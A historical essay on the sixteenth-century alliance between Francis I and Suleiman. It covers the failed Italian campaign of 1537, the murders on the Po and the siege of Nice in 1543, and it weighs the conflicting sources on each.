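Bourrilly thinks a separate military treaty unlikely. He is sure that Suleiman, his ministers, Barbarossa and La Forest worked out a common plan in the winter of 1535–36, when all of them were in Constantinople, but he admits that the documents are almost entirely missing. He argues that the commercial text had to be discreet because the French meant to show it to the pope and to Henry VIII. That explains why it contains no military clauses, but it would not have prevented a second, secret document. His stronger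 argument is that the allies had less need of a military treaty because, with a French ambassador living at the Porte, they could adjust their plans as they went along.

No written military obligation between the two rulers therefore survives from the 1530s, only a list of French requests, a letter promising friendship and a later reference to the division of conquests. The vagueness helped Francis, who could tell other Christians that he had only a trading agreement with the Turk. But it left both rulers badly exposed if their ally failed to act as promised or made a separate peace with the enemy. If one arrived late or stayed at home, the other had no dated promise to point to. They did not make a more definite agreement about a fleet until 1542, after the joint attack on Italy planned for 1537 had failed.

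Suleiman could put pressure on Francis by holding his ambassador, but Francis could not do the same because the sultan kept no ambassador in France. The Ottomans regarded a resident ambassador as both a guest and a hostage for his master's conduct, and they routinely locked up the envoys of states with which they were at war. When Ferdinand later demanded the release of one of his ambassadors, the sultan's government told him that ambassadors answered for their masters' promises. La Forest had to go with Suleiman on the campaign of 1537 and died on it. Marillac, who took over his duties, badly wanted to go home, but the sultan would not let him leave. The official reason was that the Porte would have no one to negotiate with, but Marillac thought he was a hostage.

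## Why did the joint attack on Italy planned for 1537 fail?

Francesco Sforza, duke of Milan, died childless late in 1535, and Charles took over his duchy. Francis went to war to get it. In February 1536 he invaded Savoy and Piedmont, which lay between France and Milan. Suleiman had been back from Persia for only a few weeks and had no fleet ready to help Francis.

### Ibiza and Calabria, 1536

Charles kept Francis talking while he moved slowly north from Sicily, and in August he invaded Provence. A second army under the count of Nassau besieged Péronne in Picardy for a month. Montmorency's defensive tactics, skirmishing and disease wore down the army in Provence, and Charles took little more than half of it back across the river Var on 23 September. Bourrilly remarks in the Revue historique that France was saved without the Turks.

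The Ottomans had started preparing too late. In mid-June Barbarossa was still gathering ships at Negroponte in Greece. He had 60 galleys and 35 to 40 smaller vessels, but another 30 galleys had yet to arrive, and the flat-bottomed boats for carrying horses were unfinished. Early in September he landed in Calabria, sacked and burned a fortified town, and left almost at once.

Jean de Monluc, a French agent who had left Rome on 6 August, reached Barbarossa there with a message from the king, which is now lost. Ursu thinks Francis wanted to postpone the expedition until 1537, but Monluc's own account suggests that he did not want a delay. Barbarossa consulted his officers, found that he had only thirty-six ships, and asked Monluc to make his excuses to the king, which he would be unlikely to do if Francis had asked him to wait. He then took Monluc to Constantinople to see the preparations for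 the following year.

The allies did carry out a small joint operation in the western Mediterranean. The baron de Saint-Blancard, who commanded the French galleys at Marseille, joined his twelve galleys to a galley and six smaller vessels that Barbarossa kept at Algiers. They attacked Ibiza, failed to take a tower there, and raided the Spanish coast from Tortosa to Collioure. The ships wintered at Marseille from 15 October, the first time an Ottoman squadron had done so. Barbarossa was in Constantinople with Monluc that winter, not at Marseille as some modern accounts say.

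The raid did Charles little harm, but it showed that French and Ottoman crews could sail together and share a port. In February 1537 reports reached Genoa that Saint-Blancard had escorted a Turkish envoy with a large retinue to the French court. Charles's admiral Doria hoped to catch the envoy on his way home.

### The plan for 1537

The allies planned to attack Italy from the north and south in 1537. Francis would invade Lombardy with 50,000 men, according to modern accounts. Suleiman would march to the Albanian coast and ship his army across the mouth of the Adriatic to the kingdom of Naples, while the French and Ottoman fleets worked together. Charles would have to defend Milan and Naples at the same time.

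The fullest accounts of this plan come from later writers, such as the Venetian historian Paolo Paruta, but the Ottoman preparations and the French ambassadors' letters support its main points. The plan was no secret, and in January La Forest reported from Adrianople that children in the streets were saying the expedition was against the emperor. Suleiman visited the arsenal and the gun foundry twice a day, and sent to Alexandria for artillery and fifty more galleys.

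The plan also depended on Venice, whose island of Corfu lay close to the Ottoman crossing. At Francis's suggestion, Suleiman sent his chief interpreter, Yunus Bey, to Venice early in 1537 to invite the republic into the alliance. The Venetians traded in the sultan's lands but feared the emperor, and they wanted neither Francis nor Charles as a neighbour in Milan. They refused to commit themselves. According to Antonio Longo, a Venetian whose memoir of the war Ursu printed, the Ottomans responded by seizing a rich Venetian ship near Cyprus, putting a ten per cent duty on goods in Syria and holding back merchants' capital in Constantinople.

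### Francis goes north

In the spring Francis took his main army to Artois and Picardy, and left only enough men in Piedmont to hold it.

On 7 March, Francis's own ambassadors in Venice warned him that everyone in Italy believed he meant to fight only in Flanders, leaving Charles with nobody but the Turks to deal with in Italy. They expected the Venetians to tell the Ottomans this. They knew from La Forest's letters that the sultan was already suspicious, and warned that he might not do his part. Suleiman did not leave Constantinople until 17 May, so Francis had about ten weeks to change his plans. La Forest had to assure the Ottomans that the northern campaign would not keep the king out of Italy.

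Francis was on his way back from Picardy by 1 June, when he wrote to La Forest from Tournan-en-Brie, near Paris. The letter took more than a month to arrive.

### July at Avlona

Ursu follows Longo in placing the Ottoman forces at Avlona (modern Vlorë, in Albania) in May, which makes the French look later than they were. In his only known letter, dated from Avlona on 13 July and printed by Bourrilly, La Forest writes that the sultan had arrived the evening before. Suleiman had expected the march from Salonica to take twelve days, but the Albanian mountains stretched it to more than twenty-four.

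La Forest reached this "poor, unhealthy and unpleasant little town" on 4 July, the same day as Francis's letter. The next morning he rode back to the sultan's camp, where the viziers questioned him at length about whether Francis was still committed to the war and what the pope was doing for Charles. La Forest replied that the pope was giving only five or six galleys and some money, and he admitted to his colleague in Venice that he had made the sum sound even smaller than it was. He thought the king's letter had settled the viziers' doubts. They apologised for their own slowness and promised not to give up until they had finished what they had begun.

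Nobody knows how large the army was. A merchant who had seen much of it at Skopje told French envoys in Rome that it would come to 250,000 horsemen, with 250 galleys at sea. Longo gives 200,000 people and 400 vessels of all kinds. Modern accounts go as high as 300,000 men, while one figure for the fleet at Avlona is only 100 galleys. La Forest, who was there, mentions an "infinite" number of tents but gives no total. The highest figures are hard to believe for an army that had just crossed the Albanian mountains. The army's size also mattered less than how many men it could ship to Italy, and on 13 July thirty of the fifty new horse transports still needed caulking.

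La Forest expected the first troops to sail within days and land near Brindisi. If Francis had been in Lombardy by then, Charles would have been in serious trouble. Ferrante Gonzaga, who was defending Sicily with 10,000 men and no money, feared that he would lose Messina. But by July Charles's troops had retaken Piedmont from the French, except for Turin, Savigliano and Pinerolo, which they were besieging.

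Charles had also noticed that the French galleys were still at Marseille. According to Bourrilly, he concluded that the French and the Turks would again fail to combine their attacks. He concentrated on defending Spain and left Italy largely to Doria. Doria took twenty-six galleys to Messina and captured a few Ottoman vessels, but he lost so many men that he withdrew into port.

### From Apulia to Corfu

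Towards the end of July the Ottomans landed in Apulia, the heel of Italy. They took Castro, besieged Otranto and raided the country around it. By modern accounts, they carried off about 10,000 people as slaves. About two weeks later they went back across the strait, and Suleiman turned against Venice.

Longo, who wanted to show that his republic had never meant to provoke the sultan, blames a run of accidents at sea:

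- A Venetian galley sank an Ottoman supply ship bound for Avlona because it would not lower its sails.
- Suleiman sent Yunus Bey to Corfu to complain, and Venetian galleys chased his two ships ashore, where hostile Albanians captured him. The Venetians got him released, but he went back furious.
- A Venetian commander, Alessandro Contarini, attacked one of Barbarossa's galleys and killed all the Turks aboard. He said he had taken it for a pirate.
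- A night wind blew the main Venetian fleet into some 200 Ottoman ships off Apulia. The Venetians fled and lost four galleys.

Venice chose an ambassador to apologise and began proceedings against the officers responsible. Meanwhile, Doria arranged for the sultan to obtain compromising letters from the Venetian commander, Girolamo Pesaro.

The French had tried to prevent this quarrel, but they had also made it worse. After Tunis, according to Ursu, La Forest had told the Ottomans that Venice had urged Charles to make the expedition. In the spring of 1537 the archbishop of Ragusa, a supporter of France, had Venetian dispatches to the sultan stolen and sent to La Forest, who read what he could before returning them. At Avlona he used what he had learned to advise the viziers to be "a little stiff" with the Venetian envoy but to avoid a break. When they told him that the sultan would no longer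 accept Venice as an ally, he argued that the Ottomans should. In August he fell ill, which left no one in the camp whose job was to keep the Ottomans fighting Charles.

Saint-Blancard finally left Marseille with twelve galleys on 15 August, accompanied by La Forest's secretary, Marillac. Marillac had left Constantinople in May to coordinate the campaign with Francis, and was bringing word that the king had decided to fight in Piedmont. Suleiman broke camp at Avlona on 19 August and headed for Corfu, before this news could reach him.

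The fleet appeared off Corfu on 25 or 26 August. Longo writes that 25,000 men landed with thirty guns. The fortress held 1,500 infantry, 1,500 Corfiots and, he claims, three years' food. The Ottomans burned the town outside the walls and cut down the olive trees, but their guns were so far from the fortress that the shot had little force left when it hit.

La Forest died in the first days of September, on the 9th by one account. Saint-Blancard arrived on the 10th, and the Ottomans welcomed him. He asked for a hundred galleys to raid Apulia, Sicily and Spain, but Suleiman, who had just given up the siege or was about to, refused. Longo dates the order to lift the siege to 11 September and attributes it to the strength of the fortress, days of heavy rain and trouble on the Persian border. Bourrilly places the retreat on the 15th, after several days of talks with the French, but Marillac's report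 of those talks is lost. Barbarossa left with some 7,000 captives, by Longo's count.

Saint-Blancard tried to go home, but a storm drove him onto the Greek coast. He followed Barbarossa's fleet for a time, but kept out of its attacks on Venetian islands, and sheltered at Chios. Early in 1538 he went to Constantinople to ask for food and money. The Ottomans gave him both, and he reached France in June. His twelve galleys had been away for ten months and had not fought Charles's forces.

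The French army did not cross the Alps until October 1537. Francis reached Rivoli, outside Turin, on the 31st and recovered Piedmont, but by then the Ottoman fleet had left Italian waters. That autumn an Ottoman army destroyed a large Austrian force near Eszek (Osijek, in modern Croatia). Ursu cites this victory as evidence of the "anarchy" in the alliance, because it did not help the French in Italy. But the allies' separate wars did force the Habsburgs to divide their forces and money.

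### Whose fault was it?

A later French manuscript history of the king's treaties says that Suleiman went home indignant because Francis had broken his word by fighting in Flanders. The Flanders campaign can't be the whole explanation, because the Ottomans had heard about it by the spring and marched anyway. They landed in Apulia after Francis's letter had reassured them, but in August there was still no French army in Lombardy or French fleet in the Adriatic.

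Bourrilly blames Montmorency, who favoured an understanding with Charles and had gained influence by defending Provence. He also thinks the king was too fickle to stick to any policy, and Ursu largely agrees. They may be right about the court, but neither shows that Francis meant to deceive the sultan. Francis did send the galleys and go to Piedmont, though he did both too late.

Francis also had reason to worry about his northern border, since Nassau had besieged Péronne the year before. But he responded by attacking Artois, which he had long claimed, so the threat explains only part of his decision. Bourrilly suggests that Francis also kept his main army out of Italy to avoid frightening the Venetians into siding with Charles. This is plausible, but he quotes no letter in which Francis gives that reason. If so, the plan backfired, because the French army's absence made the sultan less willing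 to stay in Apulia and so more likely to attack Venice.

Ursu thinks Suleiman preferred a war with Venice. His grandfather Bayezid II had also been tempted by Corfu when he camped at Avlona. Marillac, who knew the sultan, wrote in 1541 that Suleiman would keep a promise to Francis only if it served his own interests or he had no choice. Yet Suleiman was still trying to keep the peace with Venice in early summer. His captains executed two of their own men for seizing local people near Corfu, and he personally assured a Venetian ambassador that he would keep his agreements. He probably came to Avlona to attack Italy and changed his mind in August, after the Venetians had given him a grievance and the French had failed to support him.

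Francis did more to wreck the plan, because he went north after his own ambassadors had told him what might follow. But Suleiman chose to attack Corfu, which did more damage than going home would have, because it drove Venice to the emperor's side.

### The truce with Charles

By the end of September 1537 Venice was negotiating with Charles and Pope Paul III, and on 8 February 1538 the three announced a league against the Turks. The pope also wanted peace between Charles and Francis, so that the league could use all its strength in the east. The two rulers had already stopped fighting, first in Artois under the truce of Bomy and then in Piedmont under the truce of Monzón.

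Francis feared the league. In May he wrote that the pope and the emperor had raised a great deal of money to fight the Turks, and that they would spend it on fighting him if the Turks did not come and he had not made peace. He also still hoped, as Montmorency did, that Charles would give him Milan in return for friendship.

Francis and Charles came to Nice but would not sit in the same room, so the pope carried proposals between them. Under the Truce of Nice, signed on 18 June 1538, Francis kept Turin and Charles kept Milan. On 14 July they did meet, at Aigues-Mortes on the French coast, and declared themselves as united as two brothers. Ursu writes that Francis undertook to break with his Muslim allies and join an offensive against them. In November Charles told the Germans that Francis had promised 2,000 écus a month for the offensive. The sum was small, less than a quarter of what Francis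 had once promised Zapolya for fighting Charles's brother, but Francis had now abandoned Suleiman both by failing to act as promised and by making a separate peace with Charles.

The league soon failed. On 28 September Barbarossa defeated its fleet, under Doria, at Preveza on the west coast of Greece. Francis took no part. His new ambassador in Constantinople, Rincon, had still not heard officially about the truce. The king's letters, written in August, reached Rincon only in October. They ordered him to explain matters to the sultan as best he could and to keep the sultan's friendship.

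The French told Charles's ambassador that Marillac had brought home news that Suleiman did not mind the truce. That was impossible, since Marillac had left Constantinople before anyone there could have known of it. French merchants in the east feared arrest or massacre, but Suleiman did nothing to them. In December Rincon reported that the sultan and his viziers appeared satisfied, provided the king did nothing worse. Ursu gives much of the credit to Rincon's gifts to the viziers, and points out that Suleiman could not afford to lose France with so many Christian powers against him. Even Zapolya had made peace with Ferdinand. The victory at Preveza probably also made it easier for Suleiman to forgive the French.

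In 1539 Francis offered to arrange a truce between Suleiman and Charles. Suleiman replied that Charles must first return all the lands he had taken from Francis. Ursu suspects that Rincon suggested this answer, since he did not want a settlement. According to Longo, Rincon was urging the Ottomans to retake Castelnuovo, an Adriatic fortress they had lost, while Francis was offering peace. When the Venetians complained, Francis told their ambassador that he was the Turk's friend but could not control him. He said that if he could, he would have used the sultan's money and ships during his war with the emperor.

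The worst moment for the alliance came after Charles crossed France as the king's guest and entered Paris on 1 January 1540. From there he wrote to ambassadors and bankers that he and Francis would now make war on the infidels, intending the sultan to hear of it. According to a later French memoir, Suleiman showed Rincon the evidence and told him that it would take little to make him cut off Rincon's head. Rincon calmed the sultan down and paid Lutfi Pasha, the sultan's brother-in-law, for his help. Charles did not give Francis Milan.

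## What happened at the siege of Nice in 1543?

In October 1540 Charles gave Milan to his son Philip, and Francis gave up hope of getting the duchy through friendship. He asked Suleiman for two hundred galleys and offered to supply half of them at his own expense. John Zapolya had died that summer, and Suleiman recognised his infant son as king of Hungary, but Charles's brother Ferdinand still claimed the country. To stop Charles from helping Ferdinand, Suleiman sent Rincon home to urge Francis to attack the emperor.

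Rincon left Constantinople on 28 November, after an audience of two or three hours, and reached the French court at Blois on 5 March 1541. Francis gave him a town and its lordship. Montmorency, who had argued for peace with Charles, lost his influence and left the court in June.

Both rulers now wanted war but had not agreed on when to start it. Francis's request for galleys arrived after his ambassador, Rincon, had gone, and Ursu finds that Suleiman, who had grown suspicious, preferred to wait for Rincon's return. He also told Barbarossa to stop preparing the fleet until then. Hieronymus Laski, Ferdinand's envoy in Constantinople, reported that the Ottomans expected Rincon by Easter, which fell on 17 April, but Rincon did not leave the French court until 8 May.

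### The murders on the Po

Rincon travelled with Cesare Fregoso, whom Francis was sending to Venice. They took the short road through northern Italy, which crossed Charles's duchy of Milan. On 1 July they were at Rivoli, near Turin. Guillaume du Bellay, the French governor of Piedmont, had learned from his spies that Charles's men were waiting for them, and he urged them to go through the Alps. Rincon agreed, but Fregoso refused. However, du Bellay persuaded them to leave their instructions and letters with him to forward to Venice.

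They set off down the Po the next day. On 3 July, about three miles above the mouth of the Ticino, armed men in two boats stopped them and killed them both. Ursu writes that the marquis del Vasto, Charles's governor of Milan, had sent the boats.

For more than two months the French believed that the two men were prisoners. Charles's ambassador in Venice reported to him that the French ambassador there, Guillaume Pellicier, had fainted behind a chest when he heard of the attack. Francis seized the archbishop of Valencia and some Spanish nobles who were passing through France. He also asked Suleiman to arrest Laski, and the sultan locked him in a tower at Belgrade.

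Charles denied all knowledge of the attack, and the French had no proof that he had ordered it. But Charles's men had been watching for Rincon since 1527, and Henry VIII told the French ambassador in England that Charles had for some years offered a large reward for him. When del Vasto wanted to defend himself publicly, Charles's chief adviser, Granvelle, tried to stop him. According to *A masterclass in justification*, a study of the propaganda of these years, one danger of a public defence was that people might ask how much the emperor knew. If that worried Granvelle, he may not have been sure that Charles was innocent.

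Du Bellay's precaution helps to explain why Charles's officials could not prove that the two men were acting on the king's orders. The murders gave Francis a reason for war, which he used a year later, and both sides argued over them in print. They probably did not prevent a joint campaign by the allies in 1541, because Rincon was already so late that a fleet could hardly have reached French waters and achieved much before winter.

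### Why 1542 was lost

Pellicier advised the king that Rincon's replacement should be old enough to carry some authority, quick to invent an answer, able to speak Italian, and well supplied with money and presents. On du Bellay's recommendation, Francis chose Antoine Escalin des Aimars, known as Captain Polin. Later writers described Polin as a shepherd boy who had risen by talent alone. Bouvier, in *Antoine Escalin des Aimars*, argues that he more probably came from a family of local notables at La Garde-Adhémar, near the Rhône. Polin had commanded a fortress and fought in Piedmont, but had never served as an ambassador.

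Polin reached Venice on 21 July 1541, failed to bring the Venetians into the alliance, and left on 18 August. He found Suleiman near Buda, which the sultan entered on 2 September and put under an Ottoman governor. Polin gave him silver vessels and told him about the attack on Rincon. He argued that French preparations for war had drawn Charles to Italy and away from Hungary, and asked for a large fleet for the following year. Suleiman put off his answer until he was home, and Polin travelled with him to Constantinople, where the sultan arrived on 20 November.

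By then a storm had wrecked Charles's autumn expedition against Algiers, and he had lost most of the fleet. Francis had promised the pope that he would stay neutral while Charles fought Muslims, but his agents kept Barbarossa informed of the emperor's movements. The disaster at Algiers encouraged Suleiman, who agreed early in 1542 to send a hundred galleys against Genoa or Apulia and to lend Francis money.

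Polin then took the offer to France, reaching Venice on 19 February and the court on 8 March. After settling a plan with the king, he was back in Venice by 10 April. There he and the sultan's interpreter, Yunus Bey, tried again to win over the republic, but they obtained only its neutrality.

Bouvier dates the king's commission to Polin to 16 March 1541. Rincon was still alive then and had just arrived at court, so the date must follow the old French calendar. The commission almost certainly belongs to March 1542, when Polin was at court. Bouvier also places the detailed terms in 1541, but Ursu connects them with this second journey, and History Today's *An Ottoman Winter in Toulon* likewise dates Polin's negotiation of the details to 1542.

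The plan was much more precise than anything that survives from the 1530s:

- Suleiman would lead an army into Hungary in person. He would also send 150 galleys to the western Mediterranean, with some smaller vessels and artillery for landings.
- Francis would invade Charles's lands from the direction of Flanders and send a fleet through the Atlantic against Spain. In the Mediterranean he would support the Ottomans with forty galleys, twenty ships and a strong force of infantry.
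- The two fleets would meet at Antibes or the islands of Hyères, on the coast of Provence. Francis would have food and ammunition waiting at Antibes, so that the Ottomans could restock and begin at once.

The terms come from papers that Polin submitted in 1551, when he was on trial over the massacre of heretics at Mérindol in Provence. He was defending his record and may have made the agreement look neater than it was. His papers also say that the sultan's campaign forced the Habsburgs to pay 60,000 soldiers on the Hungarian frontier. Some modern accounts instead give 60,000 as the number of men Suleiman promised for Hungary.

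When Polin returned to Constantinople, he found the Ottomans cooler towards Francis. Suleiman remembered the truce of 1538. He objected that Francis might come to terms with Charles while the fleet was in the west, and that the fleet might then be lost or run out of food. Polin replied that if he had a hundred lives, he would pledge them all on the king's word. He overcame the opposition of a minister, Suleiman Pasha, and by Polin's account the sultan spent more than 1,200,000 ducats on the fleet. But it was too late to send it that year.

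Francis declared war on 10 July 1542 without waiting for the sultan's answer. This amazed Charles and his commanders, who had been sure that he would not move without Ottoman help. Charles could only suppose that Francis knew help was coming, but Polin had not finished negotiating.

Francis later claimed he had wanted to prove he could fight alone. *A masterclass in justification* offers a better reason. At the imperial diet in Speyer that spring, Charles had promised the German princes to lead their troops against Suleiman in Hungary. Once Charles was in the field against the Turks, Francis could not attack him without alienating the German Protestants and probably the pope and Venice too. He had to declare war before Charles set out or put it off indefinitely. His haste made diplomatic sense, but it meant that a plan to make Charles fight on every side at once began without the Ottoman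 fleet.

Francis attacked in the Low Countries and in northern Spain. In late August his eldest surviving son, the dauphin Henry, besieged Perpignan, which then belonged to Charles. The garrison held out, and Henry gave up the siege in the autumn. An Ottoman fleet off Catalonia might not have won Henry the town, but it would have forced Charles to guard his ports at the same time.

In February 1543 Charles allied with Henry VIII, who declared war on France on 22 June. By the time the Ottoman fleet reached Provence, Francis also had to worry about an English invasion.

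### Barbarossa's voyage

In April 1543 Suleiman wrote to Francis that he had granted him his fleet at Polin's request. He had ordered Barbarossa to listen to the king's instructions, and he expected his ships back before the following spring. He also warned Francis not to let Charles deceive him again with talk of peace.

Historians disagree about when the fleet left the Dardanelles. Ursu prefers April, because Polin's papers describe a voyage of three months and because the sultan set out for Hungary that month. A letter from Corfu gives 16 May, which Ursu calls improbable. But the sultan's departure is weak evidence for April, since the army and the fleet did not have to leave together.

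With Polin on board, Barbarossa sailed past Lepanto and Brindisi to Sicily, sacked Reggio in Calabria, and landed men along the coast almost every day. On 29 June the fleet appeared off Ostia, the port of Rome, and the Romans got ready to flee. Polin sent word that they had nothing to fear, because the sultan had forbidden Barbarossa to touch the pope's lands.

On 5 July the fleet was off Nice. A local memoirist, Pierre Lambert, thought the Turks meant to take the town and castle by force, but they sailed on. A few days later they reached Marseille, where François de Bourbon, count of Enghien, received them splendidly with the French fleet. According to Vatin's (2012) review of Christine Isom-Verhaaren's *Allies with the Infidels*, Barbarossa's presence in the city caused more curiosity than terror.

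Francis had ordered festivities, but he had not arranged food for the fleet or settled on a plan of war. Barbarossa sent Polin to court and gave him no more than fifteen days. Polin also reported that the Turks had taken less plunder than they had hoped and had threatened several times to mutiny, though Ursu suspects him of exaggerating.

This was a serious failure, because Francis had promised the year before to have supplies waiting on the coast. He could not claim surprise, since his own ambassador was sailing with the fleet and the sultan had written to him in April. Suleiman had also told Barbarossa to take instructions from the king, so the largest fleet in the western Mediterranean had nothing to do without a French plan.

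Polin found Francis at Marolles and pressed him until he ordered provisions. The king also told the allies to begin with either a siege of Nice or an attack on the coast of Spain.

### Why Nice?

Nice belonged to the duke of Savoy, Charles's brother-in-law. It was one of the few places the duke had kept when the French overran most of his lands in 1536. For Francis, Nice was a modest target compared with Genoa, which Suleiman had offered him galleys to attack the year before.

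Ursu does not explain why the allies chose Nice over Spain, but the city's location is a likely reason. Nice was next to Provence, so the French could bring men and guns from their own territory, and the fleet did not have to cross open water late in the summer. Taking the city would also have closed a port to Charles's admiral, Doria. But it would not have given Francis Milan, and he could expect Charles's commanders in Italy to try to save Nice.

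The allied fleet anchored on 5 August at Villefranche, the next bay east of Nice. Barbarossa had been off Nice exactly a month earlier and had spent most of the time since waiting for the French.

### The town and the citadel

Polin wrote to the people of Nice asking them to accept Francis as their lord, but they refused. The allies opened the siege five days after arriving and bombarded the town for nearly two weeks. Francis finally had a joint operation on the scale he had proposed in 1535.

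On 22 August the townspeople agreed to surrender on condition that the Turks did not plunder the town. The French marched in the next day. The citadel, on a steep hill above the town, did not surrender. Ursu describes it as well defended and almost impregnable, and the allies failed to take it before help arrived.

The allies also began to quarrel. Blaise de Monluc, a French soldier and the brother of the agent who had visited Barbarossa in 1536, wrote in his memoirs that the Turks despised the French. According to him, Barbarossa grew angry and made wounding remarks, above all when the French had to borrow powder and shot from him. The French were within a few days' march of their own arsenals, while Barbarossa had brought his ammunition from Constantinople.

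On 6 September Barbarossa wrote to Francis and the dauphin. He said the king had to send pay and food if he wanted to keep using the fleet, and should otherwise let it go home.

Del Vasto, the governor whom the French blamed for the murders on the Po, was bringing a relief force, and on 8 September the allies abandoned the siege. Ursu attributes the withdrawal to the quarrel. The relief force must have mattered too, since the allies now risked fighting a battle with an enemy fortress behind them. But Barbarossa's letter indicates that the allies had supply problems before they left, and with plenty of powder they might have battered the citadel harder in the two weeks after the town fell. On the day they withdrew, Francis ordered the people of Toulon to leave their homes so that the Ottomans could winter there.

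There was also a rumour that Barbarossa had not really wanted to win. Paolo Giovio, an Italian historian who favoured the Habsburgs, wrote that Barbarossa deliberately let Doria's galleys escape near Villefranche, and that his officers laughed about it. Each admiral supposedly knew that his master would value him less if the other were gone. People in the Adriatic had gossiped similarly in 1539, quoting the proverb that one crow does not peck out another's eyes.

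There is little reason to believe that Barbarossa and Doria had agreed to avoid battle. Polin reported in 1544 that Charles's side was spreading talk of secret dealings with Barbarossa, and Charles's side had an obvious interest in making the French distrust Barbarossa. He may well have avoided a risky battle so far from home, but he did not need an agreement with Doria to do that.

### How many ships, how many captives?

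Ursu's main figure for the Ottoman fleet, 110 galleys, comes from Polin's papers and the memoirs of Martin du Bellay, Guillaume's brother. The memoirs of the marshal Vieilleville give 112. All three sources are French, and two are memoirs written after the events, but they agree closely. Polin's number is also credible because it is forty fewer than the 150 he said the sultan had promised, and he had nothing to gain by making his embassy look less successful. Writers who put 150 galleys at Nice have probably confused the number promised with the number that came.

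Nobody offers an equally good count of the men. Meet in Nice Côte d'Azur's *Stèle en mémoire de Catherine Ségurane*, a page for visitors to the city, gives a figure of 20,000 French and Turkish troops but cites no source. Ursu writes that Francis had to feed 30,000 people at Toulon the following winter. Galleys carried large crews of rowers, so we cannot infer from that total how many soldiers Barbarossa landed at Nice.

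Modern accounts give the French either 26 or 50 galleys. Ursu, apparently following Giovio, mentions about fifty "vessels" and does not call them all galleys. Both numbers may be right if Enghien had about two dozen galleys and the rest were sailing ships and transports. Even the plan of 1542 called for only forty French galleys, so a claim of fifty at Nice would need better evidence than Giovio's total.

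The number of captives is harder to establish. Modern writers give differing figures in the thousands, and any exact number needs to be traced to an eyewitness. Ursu gives no figure, although he used Lambert, whom he considered the best source for the siege, along with Vieilleville and Pietro Gioffredo, a later historian of the region. Barbarossa's men had certainly taken captives on other coasts, and it would be surprising if they took none around Nice.

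### Who sacked the town?

Ursu writes that the besiegers sacked Nice before leaving, but doesn't say whether the French or the Turks did it. Popular accounts usually blame the Turks, who had a motive because the terms of surrender had denied them the plunder they expected.

According to Vieilleville's memoirs, however, the Turks had already left when the town was pillaged and burned, and the French blamed Barbarossa to protect their own honour. A French writer had no obvious reason to invent such a story against his own side, but Vieilleville's secretary compiled the memoirs long afterwards and was fond of anecdotes.

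Giovio's stories of Ottoman cruelty call for at least as much caution. His history was well written and very widely read, even in France, and Isom-Verhaaren argues that it did much to establish the Habsburg view of the alliance. Vatin agrees that Giovio may have lied about what the Ottomans did, but adds that readers must have found his account easy to believe.

The evidence does not settle who started the looting. The French still bear much of the responsibility, because the townspeople had surrendered to avoid being looted, and French troops had occupied the town for more than two weeks.

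In 1543 Enea Vico engraved a view of the combined French and Ottoman attack, which a Roman publisher reissued in 1602. Royal Collection Trust's *View of Nice, 1543* is a copy of the 1602 printing. The engraving confirms that people in Italy quickly learned that the siege was a joint operation. A note on the copy dates the attack to 10–22 August, but it was added in pencil, so it is not independent evidence for the dates.

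### Catherine Ségurane

In Nice the best-known person at the siege is Catherine Ségurane, a washerwoman. The story goes that she knocked down a Turkish standard-bearer with her laundry paddle and took his flag. In some versions she then bared her backside at the Turks, who fled. The city honours her every year with a procession, a mass in the local dialect and a wreath at her monument.

No known contemporary account of the siege mentions Catherine Ségurane. Her story first appears in writing in the early seventeenth century, more than sixty years later. Women may well have helped to defend the walls, as they did in many sieges, and a real incident could lie behind the legend. But her story does not explain how the siege ended, since even in the version that Meet in Nice Côte d'Azur tells visitors, the lower town surrendered despite her and only the castle held out.

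### What the allies thought of each other

Isom-Verhaaren compared French sources with two Ottoman chronicles, one still unpublished. Vatin describes the chroniclers' attitude to the campaign as matter-of-fact. They had hoped the French would be better organised, and were even more disappointed that the French could not use the opportunity the fleet gave them.

Of the French witnesses, Polin complained of mutinous soldiers who wanted plunder and Monluc of Barbarossa's contempt, but neither contradicts the Ottomans on the main point. Monluc admitted that the French had to borrow ammunition, and Polin had to beg the king for food that should already have been on the coast. The Ottoman account is probably true on this point, since the French witnesses support it even though it embarrasses their own side.

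In November 1545 Charles's envoy in Constantinople, Gerard Veltwyck, reported that the Turks were still reproaching the French for having failed to use such a good fleet. Veltwyck was glad to find the allies on bad terms. By then Francis had also made a separate peace with Charles, which gave the Turks another reason to be angry.

Isom-Verhaaren also insists that the Ottomans spared French territory and that the French profited from their help. The siege of Nice is weak evidence for the second claim. After three months at sea and a month of siege, the allies had taken a town they could not keep, and the duke of Savoy still held the citadel.

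## How did an Ottoman fleet come to winter in Toulon, and what did it cost?

When the allies abandoned the siege of Nice on 8 September 1543, Barbarossa wanted to take his fleet home. He was short of food, and his men wanted their pay. But if Bouvier is right that the voyage out began in mid-March, it had lasted more than three and a half months, so a fleet that left in September might still have been at sea in December. Galleys were long, low ships with open decks, so captains avoided sailing them in winter storms. A storm had wrecked many of Charles's ships off Algiers in October 1541.

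Francis wanted the fleet to stay in the western Mediterranean because Charles would have to guard his coasts, and the allies could begin a campaign in the spring instead of waiting until summer for ships from Constantinople. He first proposed that Barbarossa winter at Villefranche, beside Nice. Bouvier thinks he meant to threaten Nice and keep out help from the emperor. Barbarossa refused. According to Polin, he would agree only to wait at the islands of Hyères, off Provence, until the king guaranteed him food for the winter, fresh supplies in the spring and strong French forces to fight beside him.

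On 9 October Francis sent Polin instructions promising everything the fleet needed if Barbarossa would serve him again in the spring. He also promised an army so strong that Barbarossa would only have to hold the sea, and afterwards to help him recover Tunis, which Charles had taken from him in 1535. Francis left the size of that help blank, for Polin and Barbarossa to settle. Bouvier believes that Tunis persuaded Barbarossa to stay. It was probably the most attractive part of the offer, but by October it was so late in the season that he had little choice.

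Suleiman's wishes are less clear. In April he had asked for his ships back before the following spring. Polin later mentioned letters in which the sultan told Francis that the fleet should withdraw to "his borders", so that "he" could supply it more easily. Bouvier takes this as an order to return home. But Polin brought up the letters to show that Barbarossa was right to leave Villefranche, and Francis had to supply the fleet. "His borders" therefore probably meant Francis's, in which case the sultan approved of a retreat to Provence.

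### Emptying the town

Francis ordered the people of Toulon to leave on 8 September, a month before he settled terms with Barbarossa. He had already chosen the town as an alternative. Gamm's *Wintering in Toulon* quotes instructions to house 30,000 "combatants". The king thought the townspeople should not stay and mix with the Turks "because of difficulties which might arise".

Most of the men in Barbarossa's fleet can't have been soldiers. Bouvier estimates that it carried 27,500 men or more, allowing at least 250 for each of 110 galleys. He bases this on western galleys, which normally carried about 164 rowers, 50 sailors and at least 50 soldiers. If Ottoman galleys were similar, Barbarossa had about 5,500 soldiers, and most of the other men were rowers. Many of the rowers probably slept on board, since a small port could hardly have housed them all.

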